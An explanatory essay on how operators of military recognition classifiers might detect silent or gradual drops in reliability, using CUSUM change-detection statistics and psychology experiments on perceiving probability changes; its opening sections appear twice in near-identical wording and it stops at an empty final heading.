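# Whether People Notice Gradual and Abrupt Changes in Probabilistic Systems

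## What can change in a fielded classifier, and what its operator sees

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sonar trace or a frame of video, to one of a fixed set of categories. It outputs a label, often with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces use classifiers as recognition aids, which direct a person's attention to objects that may matter. gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy* reports that classifiers on the US Navy's underwater drones tell fish traps from explosives, and that sailors review images instead of going through most of the footage themselves. The US Army is training staff on the Maven Smart System, which processes battlefield imagery and full-motion video. Ukrainian drones carry software that recognises targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision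 and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews.

The operator of such an aid typically sees an image, a marked shape and a one-word label beside it. Outcome feedback, which is information about whether the label is right, may come later, for example when a patrol reaches the vehicle or a second camera gives a better view, but for many labels it never comes.

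### Reliability and the two kinds of error

An aid's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct. For example, an aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian has a reliability of 90 percent if 90 percent of its labels are correct. The other 10 percent are either false alarms, in which it labels a civilian vehicle as military, or misses, in which it labels a military vehicle as civilian.

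Suppose that 20 of every 100 vehicles are military, and that the aid correctly labels 95 percent of the civilian vehicles and 70 percent of the military ones. It then makes four false alarms and six misses per hundred vehicles. The balance between these errors depends largely on a threshold, the score above which the program labels a vehicle "military". Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A new version with eight false alarms and two misses would have the same reliability, 90 percent, but would mislabel twice as many civilian vehicles. So a constant reliability doesn't prove that the aid is unchanged. Reliability is still the natural starting point, because an operator who gets any feedback can at least count right and wrong labels.

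A single error is almost no evidence of a change. An aid that is 90 percent correct errs once in ten labels, and one that has dropped to 80 percent errs once in five, so an error is only twice as probable from the worse aid. An operator who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the aid had got worse by this much should raise that to about 2 percent after one error. A correct label then lowers it, but by less. If each outcome is independent of the last (a Bernoulli process), an unchanged aid will produce about five back-to-back pairs of errors in 500 labels, though a pair feels more alarming than a single error. Real errors tend to bunch more than that, since one oddly painted truck can stay in view for many frames, so a short run of mistakes is even weaker evidence of a change than it would be if errors were independent.

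### Abrupt or gradual, announced or silent

Changes in a fielded classifier differ in how fast they happen and in whether the operator is told about them. An abrupt change is complete between one observation and the next, while a gradual change spreads over many observations, in steps too small to stand out. A change is announced if somebody tells the operator about it, and silent otherwise. Both abrupt and gradual changes can be announced or silent, although people often speak as if "updates" were always sudden and known, and "drift" always slow and hidden.

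The easiest combination to overlook is an abrupt change that nobody announces. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) recounts how the Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" for a commercial language model since May 2024 while upgrading the model behind it through several versions. DeepSeek recorded at least one of these upgrades in its public changelog, so customers who read the changelog knew about it, but users who saw only the name did not. A change can therefore be silent for some people and not for others. The paper defines a silent update by the lack of public disclosure, but the test is stricter for a drone operator, because a note in a contractor's file does not help an operator who never receives it.

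| | Announced to the operator | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | The unit loads a new version before a mission, and the briefing covers it. | The supplier replaces the model overnight, and the name on the screen stays the same. |
| **Gradual** | Maintenance staff warn that an aid trained on summer images will lose accuracy as snow cover spreads. | The enemy improves its camouflage week by week, and nobody tells the operator that accuracy is falling. |

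A version change replaces a deployed model with another on a definite date, but the supplier can also alter an aid's behaviour without touching the model. Abraham and Bucknall separate changes to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from changes to the system around it, such as added filters or the routing of requests to different models. For a recognition aid, a new threshold or a new way of compressing the video would count as a change to the surrounding system. Reliability may also drop within the hour when a unit moves from open country into a town or fits a different camera, even though the software stays the same. The crew knows that it has moved, but may not know that the move affects the aid.

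Whether a change seems gradual or abrupt also depends on how often the observer checks the classifier's labels. A decline over two weeks is gradual for someone who checks them all day, but abrupt for someone returning from two weeks' leave.

Two silent versions of the same loss make the comparison concrete:

- **Case A.** An update cuts the vehicle aid's reliability from 90 to 80 percent overnight.
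- **Case B.** Reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent evenly over 500 observed outcomes, which is one fiftieth of a percentage point at each step.

An observed outcome is a label that the operator learns was right or wrong. If feedback arrives for one label in ten, the decline in case B takes 5,000 labels. In both cases the aid ends up erring twice as often as before, but the operator sees a different record. Over the first hundred observed outcomes, an unchanged aid would average ten errors, the aid in case A twenty, and the aid in case B eleven.

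### Why reliability drifts

Training fits a classifier to correlations in a set of example images. These correlations are useful as long as the images in service resemble the examples. *Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024), written by two US Army officers about the upkeep of military models, gives the example of a model that detects vehicles from the ground. The model may fail when the background differs from that in its training data, such as when it is trained on images of countryside but used in a town.

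The probability of meeting an input *x* with correct label *y* is *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*). Either factor can change, where *p*(*x*) is how common such an image is and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how probable each label is given that image.

Engineers call a change in *p*(*x*), the distribution of the aid's inputs, data drift. Snow may replace grass, or dust may build up on a lens. A replacement sensor may render colours differently or have a lower resolution, and nets and painted patterns may break up the outline of a truck. Some of these changes are gradual and others happen within an afternoon, though all are called drift.

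In concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the images look the same as before but the right answers are different. Suppose an army begins to carry troops in ordinary white vans. The aid still labels white vans "civilian", which was reasonable last month, but it is now wrong more often. A person who compared this month's video and labels with last month's would notice nothing odd. Only feedback on what was inside the vans could reveal the change.

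A change in the mix of vehicles can also change the aid's overall accuracy, even if each type looks the same as before. The aid described above is right about 95 percent of the time on civilian vehicles and 70 percent on military ones. Where 20 percent of the traffic is military, its overall accuracy is 90 percent. If the drone moves to a sector where 60 percent is military, overall accuracy falls to 80 percent, though accuracy on each type stays the same. A change in traffic could therefore produce the whole loss in case A without any fault in the software.

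An operator may not be able to tell from the difficulty of a scene that a classifier has become less accurate. Cruickshank and Kohtz write that changes of background or sensor that substantially degrade a model would generally not affect a person doing the same task. A truck on snow is still plainly a truck to a person, so the operator gets no warning from finding the task hard. Camouflage and decoys fool people as well, but that leaves the operator in a poor position to judge whether the classifier's answers are right.

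The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent images and install the new version. In practice, this links gradual and abrupt change, because performance declines slowly, changes abruptly at the update, and then perhaps declines again. The update should improve performance, but Case A is a hypothetical in which it goes wrong, for instance because the new training images came mostly from other terrain.

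### How often fielded models change

No public source found here gives a count of updates per year for a military recognition aid.

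## What can change in a fielded classifier, and what its operator sees

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sonar trace or a frame of video, to one of a fixed set of categories. It often also gives a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours that category. Armed forces use classifiers as recognition aids, which direct a person's attention to objects that may matter. On the US Navy's underwater drones, classifiers distinguish fish traps from explosives, and sailors review images instead of watching most of the footage, according to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*. The US Army is training staff on the Maven Smart System, which processes battlefield imagery and full-motion video. Ukrainian drones carry software that recognises targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision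 and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews.

The operator of such an aid typically sees an image, a marked shape and a word labeling it. Information about whether the label is right, known as outcome feedback, may come later, when a patrol reaches the vehicle or a second camera gives a better view, but for many labels it never comes.

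### Reliability and the two kinds of error

Suppose an aid labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian, and 90 percent of its labels are correct. That percentage is its reliability. The other 10 percent are either false alarms (civilian vehicles labeled "military") or misses (military vehicles labeled "civilian").

Suppose 20 of every 100 vehicles are military, and the aid is right about 95 percent of the civilian vehicles and 70 percent of the military ones. It then makes four false alarms and six misses per hundred vehicles. The balance depends largely on a threshold, the score above which the program labels a vehicle "military". Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A new version with eight false alarms and two misses would have the same reliability, 90 percent, but would mislabel twice as many civilian vehicles. So constant reliability doesn't prove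 that the aid is unchanged. Reliability is still the natural figure to start from, because an operator with any feedback can at least count right and wrong labels.

A single error is almost no evidence of a change. An aid that is 90 percent correct errs once in ten labels, and one that has dropped to 80 percent errs once in five, so an error is only twice as probable from the worse aid. An operator who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the aid had got worse should raise that to about 2 percent after one error. A correct label lowers the chance again, but by less than an error raises it. Two errors in a row feel more alarming, but if errors are independent, an unchanged aid will produce about five such pairs in 500 labels. Real errors tend to bunch more than that, because one oddly painted truck can be mislabelled in many consecutive frames, so a short run of mistakes is even weaker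 evidence.

### Abrupt or gradual, announced or silent

Changes in a fielded classifier differ in their pace and in whether the operator is told about them. A change is abrupt if it is complete between one observation and the next, and gradual if it spreads over many observations, with each step too small to stand out. It is announced if somebody tells the operator about it, and silent if nobody does. Both abrupt and gradual changes can be announced or silent, although people often speak as if "updates" were always sudden and known and "drift" always slow and hidden.

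The easiest combination to overlook is an abrupt change that nobody announces. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a commercial language model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, while the model behind that name has advanced through several versions. DeepSeek recorded at least one of these upgrades in its public changelog, but a user who saw only the name would not have known about it. A change can therefore be silent for some people and not for others. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update by its lack of public disclosure. For a drone operator the test is stricter, because a note in a contractor's file is no use to an operator who never receives it.

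| | Announced to the operator | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The unit loads a new version before a mission, and the briefing covers it. | The supplier replaces the model overnight, and the name on the screen stays the same. |
| Gradual | Maintenance staff warn that an aid trained on summer images will lose accuracy as snow cover spreads. | The enemy improves its camouflage week by week, and nobody tells the operator that accuracy is falling. |

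A version change replaces a deployed model with another on a definite date, but a supplier can also alter an aid's behaviour without touching the model. Abraham and Bucknall separate changes to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from changes to the system around it, such as added filters or the routing of requests to one model or another. For a recognition aid, a new threshold or a new way of compressing the video would be a change of the second kind. Some abrupt changes don't involve the software. When a unit moves from open country into a town, or fits a different camera, the aid's reliability may drop within the hour. The crew knows that it has moved but may not know that the move affects the aid.

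Whether a change seems gradual or abrupt also depends on how often the observer looks. A two-week decline seems gradual to someone who checks labels all day but abrupt to someone who returns from two weeks' leave.

Suppose the vehicle aid's reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent and the operator is not told. In case A, an update causes the whole drop overnight. In case B, reliability falls evenly over 500 observed outcomes, by one fiftieth of a percentage point at each. An observed outcome is a label whose correctness the operator learns, so if feedback arrives for one label in ten, the decline in case B takes 5,000 labels. Both cases end with an aid that errs twice as often as before, but the operator sees fewer early errors in case B. In the first hundred observed outcomes, an unchanged aid would make ten errors on average, the aid in case A twenty, and the aid in case B eleven.

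### Why reliability drifts

Training fits a classifier to correlations in a set of example images. These correlations are useful as long as the images it classifies in service resemble the examples. *Planning for AI Sustainment* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2024), by two US Army officers, discusses the upkeep of military models. It gives the example of a model that detects vehicles from the ground and may fail when the background differs from the one in its training data, such as a town instead of countryside.

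If *x* is an input image and *y* is its correct label, the probability of meeting that pair is *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*x*) is how common such an image is and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how probable the label is given that image. Either factor can change.

When *p*(*x*) changes, the aid receives different inputs, which engineers call data drift. For example, snow may replace grass, dust may build up on a lens, a replacement sensor may have different colours or a lower resolution, or nets and painted patterns may break up the outline of a truck. Despite the name, data drift can be gradual or happen within an afternoon.

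Concept drift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), where the images look the same as before but the right answer is different. Suppose an army begins to carry troops in white vans. The aid still labels a white van "civilian", as it had good reason to do last month, but is now wrong more often. A person who compared this month's video and the aid's labels with last month's might notice nothing odd. Only feedback on what was inside the vans would reveal the change.

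Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of vehicles, even if each type looks the same as before. The aid described above correctly classifies 95 percent of civilian vehicles and 70 percent of military ones, so it is right 90 percent of the time where 20 percent of the traffic is military. If the drone moves to a sector where 60 percent is military, overall accuracy falls to 80 percent. This is the same loss as in case A, but the software has no fault and its accuracy on each type is unchanged.

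An operator may not be able to tell from the difficulty of a scene that the classifier is making more errors. According to Cruickshank and Kohtz, changes of background or sensor that substantially degrade a model would generally not affect a person doing the same task. A person can still easily recognize a truck on snow, for example, so the operator has no difficulty of their own to serve as a warning. Camouflage and decoys also fool people, but this leaves the operator poorly placed to judge whether the classifier's answers are right.

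The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent images and install the new version. Gradual and abrupt change are therefore linked in practice. Performance declines slowly, jumps at the update, then perhaps declines again. The update should improve performance, but Case A supposes one that worsens it, for instance because the new training images came mostly from other terrain.

### How often fielded models change

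Most published figures on update frequency are targets, claims or planning estimates rather than counts of actual updates. Cruickshank and Kohtz argue that a vehicle-detecting model needs retraining at least every time the type of environment changes and every time a unit wants to detect new objects. They think this could happen several times in a single operation, and that retraining can be as frequent as daily in a hostile, changing environment. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms build small models on small datasets partly so they can retrain them quickly, because the enemy keeps getting better at evading recognition.

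The US Navy's programme for mine recognition, Project AMMO, has the same aim. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a short page from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists monitoring after deployment and rapid retraining among the requirements but gives no interval. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reports that an update used to take up to six months and that the contractor, Domino Data Lab, claims to have cut that to days. The company's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. The Navy had no immediate comment, and the claim concerns how fast an update can be ready, not how often crews receive one.

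In January, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, set a goal of putting the latest general-purpose models from commercial developers into use within 30 days of their public release, with rapid updates at every level of the force. The goal does not specifically cover target recognisers. If they were updated about every 30 days, an operator who learned the outcome of 20 labels a day would need 25 days to collect 500 outcomes, and by then the next version would be nearly due.

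### Expectations, and three responses to a change

CSIS reports that in Ukraine, people still decide whether to engage a target and can override the autonomous functions. The operator therefore has to catch the aid's mistakes, and how hard operators look for mistakes depends on how many they expect. Training on drones with autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and about a day, which is too short to learn an error rate first-hand, so those expectations must come largely from use.

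Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that users learn over time which outputs to expect and when to trust them, and that after an update this understanding may stay anchored to the earlier state of the system. Users can then keep trusting a system that has silently changed, even when the grounds for that trust are gone. The argument is conceptual, with a medical illustration, and experiments are needed to show how long real users stay anchored. It also applies to the use of force. In case A, the operator reviews labels expecting one in ten to be wrong, when one in five is. A person still approves each engagement, but does so based on experience with an earlier version.

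An operator may respond to a change in the classifier in three ways, and studies of operators do not always measure the same one. Noticing means coming to believe that the classifier has changed and being able to report it. Adjusting means revising one's estimate of the classifier's reliability. Reliance is how often the operator accepts a label without checking it.

An operator can adjust to a change without noticing it. Suppose an operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy moves, after every outcome, by one fiftieth of the gap between that outcome and the estimate, with a correct label counted as 100 percent and an error as zero. From 90 percent, one error lowers the estimate to 88.2 and one correct label raises it to 90.2. A hundred outcomes into case A, the estimate stands at about 81 percent on average, close to the truth, and the operator has never had to think that anything happened.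 The operator might give different figures if asked in June and again in August, yet deny that the aid had changed.

That is good enough for the operator's own decisions, but it doesn't help the next shift or give the maintenance staff a reason to examine the new version or restore the old one. Someone has to notice the change and tell them.

Reliance can change independently of both. A tired operator may check fewer labels without changing their opinion of the aid, and a new order may require operators to check every label. An operator who has noticed the drop to 80 percent may also reasonably keep accepting labels as before if they would do worse without the aid. A log of accepted and overruled labels therefore isn't enough by itself to establish whether anyone noticed a change.

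## How much evidence it takes to reveal a change

An operator who has learned the outcomes of only thirty labels since an update may not yet have enough evidence to notice a change. Judging whether operators are slow requires knowing how soon anyone could have detected the change from the record. Statisticians estimate this with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the evidence. In this section, the ideal observer uses a series of labels marked right or wrong to detect a drop in the aid's reliability.

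The detection delay is the number of outcomes between a change and the observer's report of it. A false alarm about change is a report of a change when none has occurred, and is separate from the classifier's own false alarms. Any observer can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms about change, so a delay means little without its false-alarm rate. The figures below are for a rate of one false alarm about change per 1,000 observed outcomes, or about one every seven weeks for an operator who learns 20 outcomes a day.

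### Scoring right and wrong labels

In case A, the overnight drop from 90 to 80 percent, an error is twice as probable from the changed aid (0.2 against 0.1), and a correct label is slightly less probable (0.8 against 0.9). If outcomes are independent, the observer can multiply these ratios together to compare the two explanations of a whole record. Adding their logarithms does the same job and is easier. The logarithm of such a ratio is a log-likelihood ratio, and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat:

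- an error scores ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693
- a correct label scores ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118

One error therefore offsets about six correct labels. *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye* uses the same arithmetic to track surgeons as they learn a technique, with an acceptable failure rate of 15 percent and an unacceptable rate of 30 percent. A failure again counts for 0.693, because the unacceptable rate is again double the acceptable one, and a success counts for −0.194.

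The British statistician E. S. Page published the standard way of using these scores in 1954. His procedure is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it has four steps:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After each observed outcome, add its score.
3. If the sum is now below zero, put it back to zero.
4. Report a change when the sum reaches a fixed threshold.

In symbols, *W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), where *W* is the sum and *Z* the score of the latest outcome.

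The third step, which stops the sum from falling below zero, keeps a long good record from hiding a recent failure. While the aid is still 90 percent correct, the sum falls by an average of 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.037, per outcome. Without the floor at zero, a thousand outcomes from a good aid would take the sum down to about −37, and after the update it would need more than 800 outcomes to climb back to zero. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that with the floor, the sum always equals the strongest evidence for a change at any past date. The observer therefore doesn't need to know when the update happened.

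Suppose the sum is at zero and the aid makes an error. The sum rises to 0.693, and six correct labels bring it back to zero. Two errors in a row raise it to 1.386, and it then takes twelve correct labels to return. With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, ten errors in a row would trigger a report. A longer stretch that includes correct labels would also trigger one if errors were frequent enough. On average, the sum rises when the error rate is above 14.5 percent and falls when it is below.

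The threshold is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, because a sum that high means the recent outcomes are 1,000 times as probable from an 80 percent aid as from a 90 percent aid. From any given starting point, an unchanged aid has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever producing a record that favors 80 percent so strongly. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved that this limit guarantees an average of at least 1,000 outcomes between false alarms.

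### How the delay depends on the size of the drop

Once reliability has dropped to 80 percent, the sum rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.0444 nats per outcome. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new error rate and the old one. If *p* is the old error rate and *q* the new one, it is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The observer needs about ln *A* nats, where *A* is the number of observations between false alarms about change, and collects *D* nats per observation. So the delay is roughly

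ln *A* / *D*.

In case A that is 6.9/0.0444, or about 156 outcomes. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that as false alarms become very rare, no procedure can have a shorter average delay than this formula gives, and that CUSUM achieves it. This is the average delay under the least favourable circumstances, which for CUSUM means that the sum is at zero when the change comes. If a couple of chance errors have already raised the sum, CUSUM reports the change sooner.

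The formula is a first-order estimate that leaves out terms that matter less as *A* grows but still matter a lot at one false alarm per 1,000 outcomes. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the more exact form, (ln *A* − constant)/*D*, where the constant is large for small changes. The threshold of ln 1,000 is stricter than necessary because starting points that lie close together share nearly all their outcomes, so their false alarms cluster instead of adding up. In case A, a sum with that threshold would run for tens of thousands of outcomes between false alarms, so an observer allowed one per 1,000 can use a much lower threshold.

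A standard approximation, which treats the sum as moving continuously, gives a closer figure. It sets the height *h* so that exp(*h*) − *h* − 1 = *A* · *D*′, where *D*′ is the average fall of the sum per outcome while the aid is unchanged (0.0367 in case A). The delay is then (*h* − 1 + exp(−*h*))/*D*. For case A, *h* is 3.72 and the delay is about 62 outcomes.

| Change in reliability | Evidence per outcome (nats) | First-order delay | Closer estimate |
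|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 0.511 | 14 | 10 |
| 90% to 80% (case A) | 0.0444 | 156 | 62 |
| 90% to 85% | 0.0122 | 565 | 143 |
| 75% to 65% | 0.0247 | 280 | 95 |

The first-order figure suits planning because it is easy to calculate and errs on the side of caution. But it is too lenient a standard for judging people, because someone who noticed the change in case A after 100 outcomes, with one false alarm per 1,000, would still be slower than the ideal observer.

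Small drops take so long to detect because the evidence per outcome grows roughly with the square of the change:

*D* ≈ (*q* − *p*)² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

Halving the drop halves the number of extra errors. It also roughly halves the evidence each error provides, because an error is now one and a half times as probable from the changed aid as from the unchanged one, instead of twice as probable. Together these effects cut the evidence to about a quarter, and the first-order delay rises from 156 to 565. The more accurate estimates rise less steeply, from 62 to 143, but the gap between these two estimates widens as the observer becomes less tolerant of false alarms.

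The bottom row of the table is also a ten-point drop, but by the first-order figures it takes nearly twice as long to detect as case A because of the *p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. The results of an aid that is right three times in four vary more by chance than those of one that is right nine times in ten, so the same ten-point drop is harder to see.

Reducing false alarms takes fairly little extra evidence by comparison. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general rule that the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a change grows only in proportion to it. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the threshold. In case A, this requires about 52 more outcomes.

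These delays are averages, and individual delays vary widely. In *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, Crowder (2023) simulated a CUSUM on parts that pass or fail inspection. When the defect rate was 6 percent instead of the normal 1 percent, half of the 10,000 simulated runs raised an alarm within about 30 parts, but it took about 100 parts for 95 percent of them to do so. At the normal rate, half the runs gave a false alarm within about 410 parts, though some lasted well over 1,700. An operator who takes twice the average delay to notice a change may just have had an unlucky sequence.

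### An observer who expects changes

CUSUM needs a threshold but no assumption about how often changes happen. Many psychologists use a different ideal observer, which starts from a hazard rate, the probability that a change occurs at any given observation. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) sets out the calculation for a world that switches between two states. After each observation, the observer shrinks its previous belief to allow for the chance that the world has just switched, then adds the new log-likelihood ratio. Old evidence keeps its full weight if the hazard rate is zero, while only the latest observation affects the belief if the rate is one half.

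This shrinking limits how certain the observer can be that the aid is still good. If the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, the odds before each new outcome are at most 999 to 1, however well the aid has performed. The log of those odds is 6.9 nats, the same distance that the CUSUM sum has to climb to reach ln 1,000. Someone who expects a change every hundred outcomes has at most 4.6 nats to overcome, and so will accept a change sooner but raise more false alarms. An ideal observer who believes that changes are rare is therefore slow to accept one. An operator who is equally slow isn't necessarily making a mistake, and may reasonably believe that the supplier seldom alters the aid.

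### When reliability falls gradually

In case B, the even decline over 500 outcomes, the evidence per outcome grows from almost nothing and approaches case A's 0.0444 nats only near the end. The first hundred outcomes give about 4.4 nats in case A and 0.07 in case B.

Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that keep developing after they begin. To a first approximation, the delay is the number of observations it takes for the accumulated divergence to reach ln *A*. For a steady decline this is easy to work out. Let the error rate rise by *r* per observation. After *t* observations it has risen by *rt*, and the quadratic approximation puts the evidence from that observation at

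*r*²*t*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

Adding this up over all the observations so far gives

*r*²*t*³ / (6*p*(1 − *p*)),

and setting the total equal to ln *A* gives

*t* = (6*p*(1 − *p*) ln *A* / *r*²)^(1/3).

In case B, *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.0002, so *t* is about 450 outcomes. The exact divergence gives about 480, because the quadratic approximation overstates the evidence once the error rate is well above 10 percent. After 480 outcomes, the decline is nearly over and the aid's reliability is down to about 80.4 percent. Halfway through the decline, at 85 percent reliability, the record contains only about 1 of the 6.9 nats needed.

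The drift therefore takes three times as long to detect as the jump, but for most of that time the aid is still nearly as good as it was. By the first-order estimates, the aid in case A makes about 16 more errors than an unchanged aid would have made before the observer reports the change (one extra error in every ten of the 156 outcomes). The aid in case B makes about 23 more. For an ideal observer who knows what form the change will take, drift takes far longer to detect than a sudden drop, but the aid does not make many more errors before the observer detects it.

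These error counts are probably too high, for the same reason that 156 is. The closer estimate for case A corresponds to about 2.75 nats instead of 6.9, and about 6 extra errors. If 2.75 nats were also enough in case B, which is only a rough guess, the delay would be about 350 outcomes and there would be about 12 extra errors, only about six more than for the jump.

If the same ten-point fall takes 5,000 outcomes instead of 500, the first-order delay is about 2,170 outcomes. By then, reliability has fallen by a little over four points and the aid has made about 47 extra errors. A decline that is ten times slower therefore takes four and a half times as long to detect and causes about twice as many extra errors before it is detected.

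Some declines also reverse, as when snow melts or a unit moves back to the terrain the aid was trained on. Liang and colleagues consider changes that fade, so that each observation provides less evidence than the one before. If the evidence per observation shrinks as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations since the change, the total grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and even the best procedures perform very badly. An observer who misses the early part of such a change may never collect enough evidence to report it.

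The evidence needed also depends on which change the observer is looking for. The scores of +0.693 and −0.118 suit a jump to 80 percent. In case B, their sum falls on average until the error rate passes the break-even point of 14.5 percent, about 226 outcomes into the decline, though a chance run of errors could raise it sooner. An observer who expects drift can give more weight to the latest outcomes, since any loss of reliability will be greatest at the end.

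### When the drop affects only one class

An update may damage the aid's labels for only one category and leave most of the others as good as before. Suppose that fuel trucks make up 5 percent of the vehicles, and that the aid's reliability on them falls from 90 to 80 percent. Each fuel-truck outcome provides as much evidence as an outcome in case A, but only one outcome in twenty involves a fuel truck. Collecting the 156 relevant outcomes therefore takes about 3,100 outcomes in all, or about 1,200 by the closer estimate. At 20 outcomes a day, 3,100 outcomes take five months. If the aid gets a new version every 30 days, the faulty version will be replaced long before then.

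This assumes that the observer keeps a separate sum for fuel trucks. It can do this without suspecting them in advance by keeping a sum for every class. If there are twenty equally common classes and each sum gives one false alarm per 1,000 outcomes in its own class, the twenty sums together give one false alarm per 1,000 outcomes overall, the same rate as before.

An observer who looks only at the overall record gets much less evidence from each outcome. If the aid was 90 percent reliable on every class before the drop, its overall reliability falls only to 89.5 percent, and each outcome provides about 0.00014 nats of evidence. At that rate, it would take about 50,000 outcomes to accumulate ln 1,000 nats. An observer who accepts a false alarm every 1,000 outcomes will report a change long before that, but the report will be very weak evidence of a change, because the average wait for a report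 is about 700 outcomes after the drop and 1,000 without it.

An operator with a general sense of how well the aid performs is in much the same position. The aid could become dangerous for one kind of vehicle while its overall performance still seems normal.

### Which way the assumptions err

The calculation assumes that the old and new reliability are known. Most research on the problem sets the false-alarm rate for a given starting distribution, as Mei (2006) points out in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*. But an operator has to learn the starting reliability from experience. After 100 outcomes, an estimate of 90 percent has a standard error of three percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 87 or 93 percent. An operator who assumes 90 percent will have too many false alarms if the true figure is 87 and will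 be slow to notice a fall if it is 93.

The size of the drop is usually unknown as well. An observer can try every possible size and keep the one that fits best, but this makes false alarms more likely. Lorden's guarantee for such a procedure would require raising the threshold in this example from 6.9 to about 14 nats if the observer looks for any drop of five points or more. Bartroff and Tartakovsky say such guarantees are usually too pessimistic, so the increase actually needed should be smaller. Not knowing the rates still makes a real observer slower than the table suggests.

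The delays also count only outcomes that the operator learns, so they understate the number of labels needed when some outcomes stay unknown. If the operator gets feedback on a random one in ten labels, learning 156 outcomes takes about 1,560 labels. Feedback that comes mainly for certain kinds of label is a harder problem, because the aid's reliability on those labels may differ from its overall reliability.

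Assuming that errors are independent is also optimistic. Five errors in a row on the same oddly painted truck are really one mistake, but they add 3.5 nats, about half the threshold of 6.9. A second such truck soon afterwards could set off a false alarm. The observer can count each vehicle once or raise the threshold, but both lengthen the delay, at least when measured in frames. If errors began to cluster without becoming more common, the aid would have changed, but these scores aren't designed to detect that.

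One assumption errs the other way, because the ideal observer here knows only whether each label was right, and other signals may carry much more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. Its detector uses 33 measurements for each token (a word or piece of a word), which together carry an estimated 3.5 nats, nearly 80 times as much as one outcome in case A. A recognition aid's confidence scores might also shift as soon as a new version is installed, before anyone has learned whether any label was right. An operator who sees those scores, or who can tell a false alarm from a miss, has more information than the ideal observer and could in principle detect the change sooner.

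## How well people notice an abrupt, unannounced change

An ideal observer needs an average of about 62 outcomes to report the overnight drop in case A, if it may raise one false alarm per 1,000. Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people tasks much like this one, with flashing lights or coloured balls instead of right and wrong labels. The participants know that the probability of an outcome can jump, but nobody tells them when.

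### Two experiments on sudden jumps

In *Continuous Estimation of a Time-Varying Probability*, Gordon Robinson (1964) asked people to watch two flashing lights and move a lever to show how probable one of them currently was. Occasionally, that probability jumped by between .06 and .64. If one light represents a correct label and the other an error, the lever shows an operator's running estimate of the aid's reliability. Case A is a jump of .10, near the bottom of Robinson's range.

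Fifty years later, Charles Gallistel and colleagues collected much longer records in *The Perception of Probability* (2014). Ten people each watched 10,000 draws with two possible outcomes. The hidden probability had a .005 chance of changing on each draw, so it changed about 50 times per person. Participants kept a running estimate of the probability and also reported when they thought it had changed, so the experiment covered both adjusting and noticing.

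The median delay in reporting a change was about 10 draws, and nine of the ten people detected between 77 and 100 percent of the changes. They also reported changes that had not happened, and sometimes withdrew a report after seeing more draws.

The ten draws are not directly comparable with the ideal observer's 62 outcomes, because the jumps in the experiment were much larger than the change in case A. Each jump changed the odds at least fourfold. For an aid that is 90 percent correct, a fourfold fall would take the odds of being right from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69 percent. In case A the odds fall only from 9:1 to 4:1, a smaller change than any in the experiment.

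A draw in this experiment gives much more evidence of a change than an outcome in case A. A jump from 50 to 80 percent, which just meets the fourfold rule, gives 0.19 nats per draw, or about 1.9 nats in ten draws. Getting that much evidence takes 43 outcomes in case A. A mid-sized jump, from 30 to 80 percent, gives 5.3 nats in ten draws, which takes 120 outcomes in case A. If people need about the same amount of evidence whatever the size of the jump, a delay of ten draws in this experiment would mean a delay of at least 40 outcomes in case A, and probably many more.

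### What a short delay means

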